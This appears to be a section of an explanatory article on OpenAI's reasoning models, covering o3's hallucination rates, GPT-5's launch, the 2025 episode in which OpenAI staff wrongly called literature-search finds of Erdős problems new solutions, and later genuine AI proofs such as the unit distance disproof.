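Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see all the questions and solutions except a holdout set. Epoch admitted that it had not made this clear enough. OpenAI's access does not show that it trained on the problems, but it made independent testing more important.

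The released o3 also made things up more often than o1. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 and 16% for o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right and more wrong ones. The increase was an exception to the steady decline in hallucinations that Power had described in 2023, and it came from the training he had praised.

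As a product, though, o3 improved on o1-preview. It could use tools such as Python, and OpenAI said it typically answered in under a minute. According to thezvi's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, ordinary subscribers were still limited to 50 messages a week, the same limit o1-preview had after its first few days.

### Reasoning for all ChatGPT users

GPT-5 brought built-in reasoning to all ChatGPT users, including free users, in August 2025. ChatGPT would now automatically reason for longer when a question needed it, a feature OpenAI had said it was working on when it launched o1. Interconnects had doubted that o1 would succeed as a separate product.

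Power was right about o1 at the time, but the limits he described did not last long. GPT-5 came out less than eleven months after o1-preview, while ChatGPT had come out nearly two and a half years after GPT-3. OpenAI had a large advantage the second time because it already had a popular product to put the new model in.

That advantage also makes "another ChatGPT moment" hard to judge. Power did not say what would count as one, what he meant by "soon", or whether it had to come from a reasoning model. ChatGPT introduced millions of people to a kind of software they had never used, while GPT-5 upgraded something they already had. The closest similarity is that both required users to know less. ChatGPT users no longer had to write a pattern of examples for the model to continue, and GPT-5 users no longer had to work out which of their questions called for a reasoning model.

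## GPT-5 and later: the Erdős problems claim and its correction

In October 2025, ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Power wrote on X, "Wow, finally large breakthroughs at previously unsolved problems!!" Mathematicians had already solved the problems, and GPT-5 had found the published solutions. At least one other person at OpenAI had made the same mistake before Power, although the first post about the work had described it correctly.

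### What "open" meant

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* gives one of the more famous ones as an example. The problem is whether 4/n can be written as the sum of three fractions 1/x, 1/y and 1/z for every whole number n from 2 upwards. For n = 5, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20 works. Other Erdős problems are obscure, and hardly anyone has worked on them.

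The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in early 2023 for his own use and put them on erdosproblems.com. Erdős had stated some of them unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he hoped that modern techniques would clear up many of the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* reported that the site had 1,103 problems by October 2025.

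Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. Usually nobody has solved it, but one person can't read all of mathematics, and a solution may be in a paper that uses different terms or never mentions Erdős.

### From "listed as open" to "unsolved"

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site one idle evening that October. He typed a problem into ChatGPT and got the reply that there was already a reference for it. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently taken leave from a university post to work at OpenAI.

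Sebastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, announced the find on 11 October. He called GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of the model, "superhuman at literature search". He said it had "solved" problem 339 "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". The full sentence made clear that this was not a new proof.

On 17 October Sellke quoted Bubeck's post and wrote that he and Sawhney had "pushed further on this". Using thousands of GPT-5 queries, they had "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open" and partial progress on 11 others. "Found solutions" could mean that they had worked the solutions out or looked them up, and readers had to open Bubeck's earlier post to see which. Another clue was that Sellke's list of ten included problem 339, which Bubeck had already described as solved.

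Kevin Weil, the vice president in charge of OpenAI for Science, quoted Sellke's post and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He also mentioned the partial progress on the other 11, and said that all of the problems had been "open for decades". In calling the 10 problems "previously unsolved", Weil mistook a remark about Bloom's list for a claim that nobody had solved them. Bubeck also posted again that day, and a commenter in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage recalled that his post opened by announcing that an AI revolution in science had "officially begun".

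Reports of the episode don't show which post Power was quoting. Weil's is the most likely because he used the phrase "previously unsolved" and Sellke did not, but the wording alone isn't conclusive. Neither post contains the phrase "large breakthroughs".

OpenAI staff should have checked the claim before repeating it. Bubeck had earlier written that GPT-5 could solve "MINOR open math problems", the kind that would take a good PhD student a day or a few days. Solving ten problems that had resisted mathematicians for decades would have been much harder for the same model. Sellke worked at the company and could have explained what he meant in one message.

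### The correction

Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and that he personally had not known about them. In *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) also quotes Bloom calling the search itself "already useful and impressive enough".

Weil admitted that he had misunderstood Sellke's post, "embarrassingly enough". He still thought the result was "very cool" but said he had used the wrong words, and he deleted his own post. Bubeck deleted his second post the next day and apologised, saying that people had misunderstood him.

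The coverage mentions no deletion, correction or later comment by Power. Nusca refers to apologies from OpenAI staff who had amplified the claim, and The Decoder reports that most of the original posts disappeared, but neither names him.

### What GPT-5 had actually done

Old proofs can be hard to find by keyword when mathematicians use different names for the same thing, or when the result needed is a special case of a theorem about something else. A language model can search by meaning. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saw AI's most immediate use in mathematics as speeding up tedious tasks such as literature searches, with human experts still reviewing the results.

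The partial results show why the search was worth doing. For problem 827, Sellke reported that Erdős's own paper contained an error and that GPT-5 had found later work by two other mathematicians that explained and fixed it. Someone who started from Erdős's paper without knowing this could have wasted months. The search also did some of what Bloom had originally wanted from the site, by identifying problems that no longer needed attention.

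Models do invent references, but a mathematician can quickly check one by looking up the paper and seeing whether it contains the theorem. One researcher in the Hacker News discussion guessed that about half the sources were made up when he used chatbots for very deep searches. He still found them hugely useful, because a false lead took only minutes of his time and a real paper might be one he would never have found otherwise. Power had recommended this kind of use in 2023, with the AI collecting material and an expert checking it.

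By early 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved on Bloom's website, according to Scientific American, and most of that help was still literature search.

### The critics and Bubeck's defence

Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said OpenAI had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on Shakespeare's line about a man blown up by his own bomb.

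Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of OpenAI, made the fullest case against the company in *Erdosgate*. He argued that an extraordinary claim needed careful vetting and that too many people had believed what they wanted to believe. About 100,000 people had seen Bubeck's post. The episode reminded Marcus of 2019, when OpenAI said its robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube. He had thought that claim misleading too, and says the company refused to correct it.

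Some of the criticism went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had pointed to other people's papers. OpenAI's staff made the false claim of originality.

Their defenders blamed X, which shows readers only the nearer post when someone quotes a post that itself quotes another, so Weil's followers could not see Bubeck's explanation from 11 October. One commenter on Hacker News thought this was an easy and honest mistake. It was probably honest, but missing context doesn't explain it, because Weil said that he himself had misread Sellke. The phrase "previously unsolved" would also have been false even if Bubeck's post had been visible.

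Bubeck later defended himself in a long post, which Marcus quotes. He said he was excited about AI helping researchers to navigate and connect what people already know, never about AI "discovering new results on their own". He said he had meant "solved" in the first post as a joke, and now recognised that the moment called for "a more serious tone".

Marcus had already dismissed Bubeck's first explanation, that people had misunderstood him, writing that he knew nobody who believed it. But Bubeck's post of 11 October is good evidence for that explanation, since he said openly in it that the solution was 20 years old. His second post is harder to excuse because, as The Decoder pointed out, he knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still chose the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

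### Real solutions

Soon afterwards, in November 2025, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* presented short case studies from physics, biology, materials science and other fields. They included four new mathematical results, which the human authors had carefully verified. The paper called its contributions "modest in scope but profound in implication", and it described where the model fell short and where people had to step in.

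One of the four was a solution to a problem that Erdős posed in 1992. GPT-5 reached it with guidance from human experts, according to Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes*. So within weeks of the October posts, GPT-5 had helped to solve one Erdős problem that really was unsolved. That problem was not among the ten in Weil's post. Those ten had published solutions before anyone asked GPT-5 about them, so his claim and Power's were false when they made them.

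Later models needed less help. Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 281, in number theory. Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model's proof, but Tao confirmed that it was rather different from them.

Tao also warned that people publicise successes and rarely mention failures. In a database of attempts on Erdős problems, the success rate was only 1–2% at that time. According to The Decoder, he added that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones. The number of Erdős problems a model has solved is therefore weak evidence of its ability unless one knows which problems they were.

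The next well-known solution was to Erdős problem 1196, a 60-year-old problem that experts had tried. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, as is true of the primes. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the problem statement in a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The model found a solution in about 80 minutes and took another 30 to write it up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

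The proof used Markov processes, random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. Tao said it revealed a previously undescribed connection between these processes and how whole numbers break down into factors. He thought this would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the one problem. Mathematicians then used the idea to prove further theorems, again with help from OpenAI's models.

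On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a bigger result. An internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a unit-spaced three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs. In larger grids, a carefully chosen spacing makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. To disprove this, the model had to find a fixed ε above zero and arrangements of more and more points in which the number of pairs always exceeded n^(1+ε).

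Previous attempts had mostly looked for variations on the square grid. The model instead built a lattice, or regular pattern of points, in a higher dimension, where symmetries allowed many more pairs to be the same distance apart. It then projected this lattice onto the plane. According to the Mathematical Association of America, the result looks nothing like a grid, and nobody can draw it on paper even for a small number of points. Mathematicians had to tidy up the model's output to make the proof easy to follow.

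This time OpenAI showed the work to outside mathematicians first and published their reactions. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found "exciting in itself". Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that Bloom signed a paper verifying it. Even The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, which jokingly calls itself "human copium", described it as the first truly impactful intellectual contribution for which AI had to get explicit credit.

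Coverage of these results quotes mathematicians and, occasionally, Power's colleagues. The press does not seem to have published any substantive remark by Power about GPT-5's launch, its successors or GPT-6 Astra. When Astra came out in September 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the model a "generational leap".

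AI now solves open Erdős problems in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which settled many of the 68 problems Bloom had selected for Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*. Answers on that benchmark must be complete proofs or disproofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can show that a proof is correct but not that it is new, so somebody still has to search the literature to find out whether an "open" problem had already been solved.
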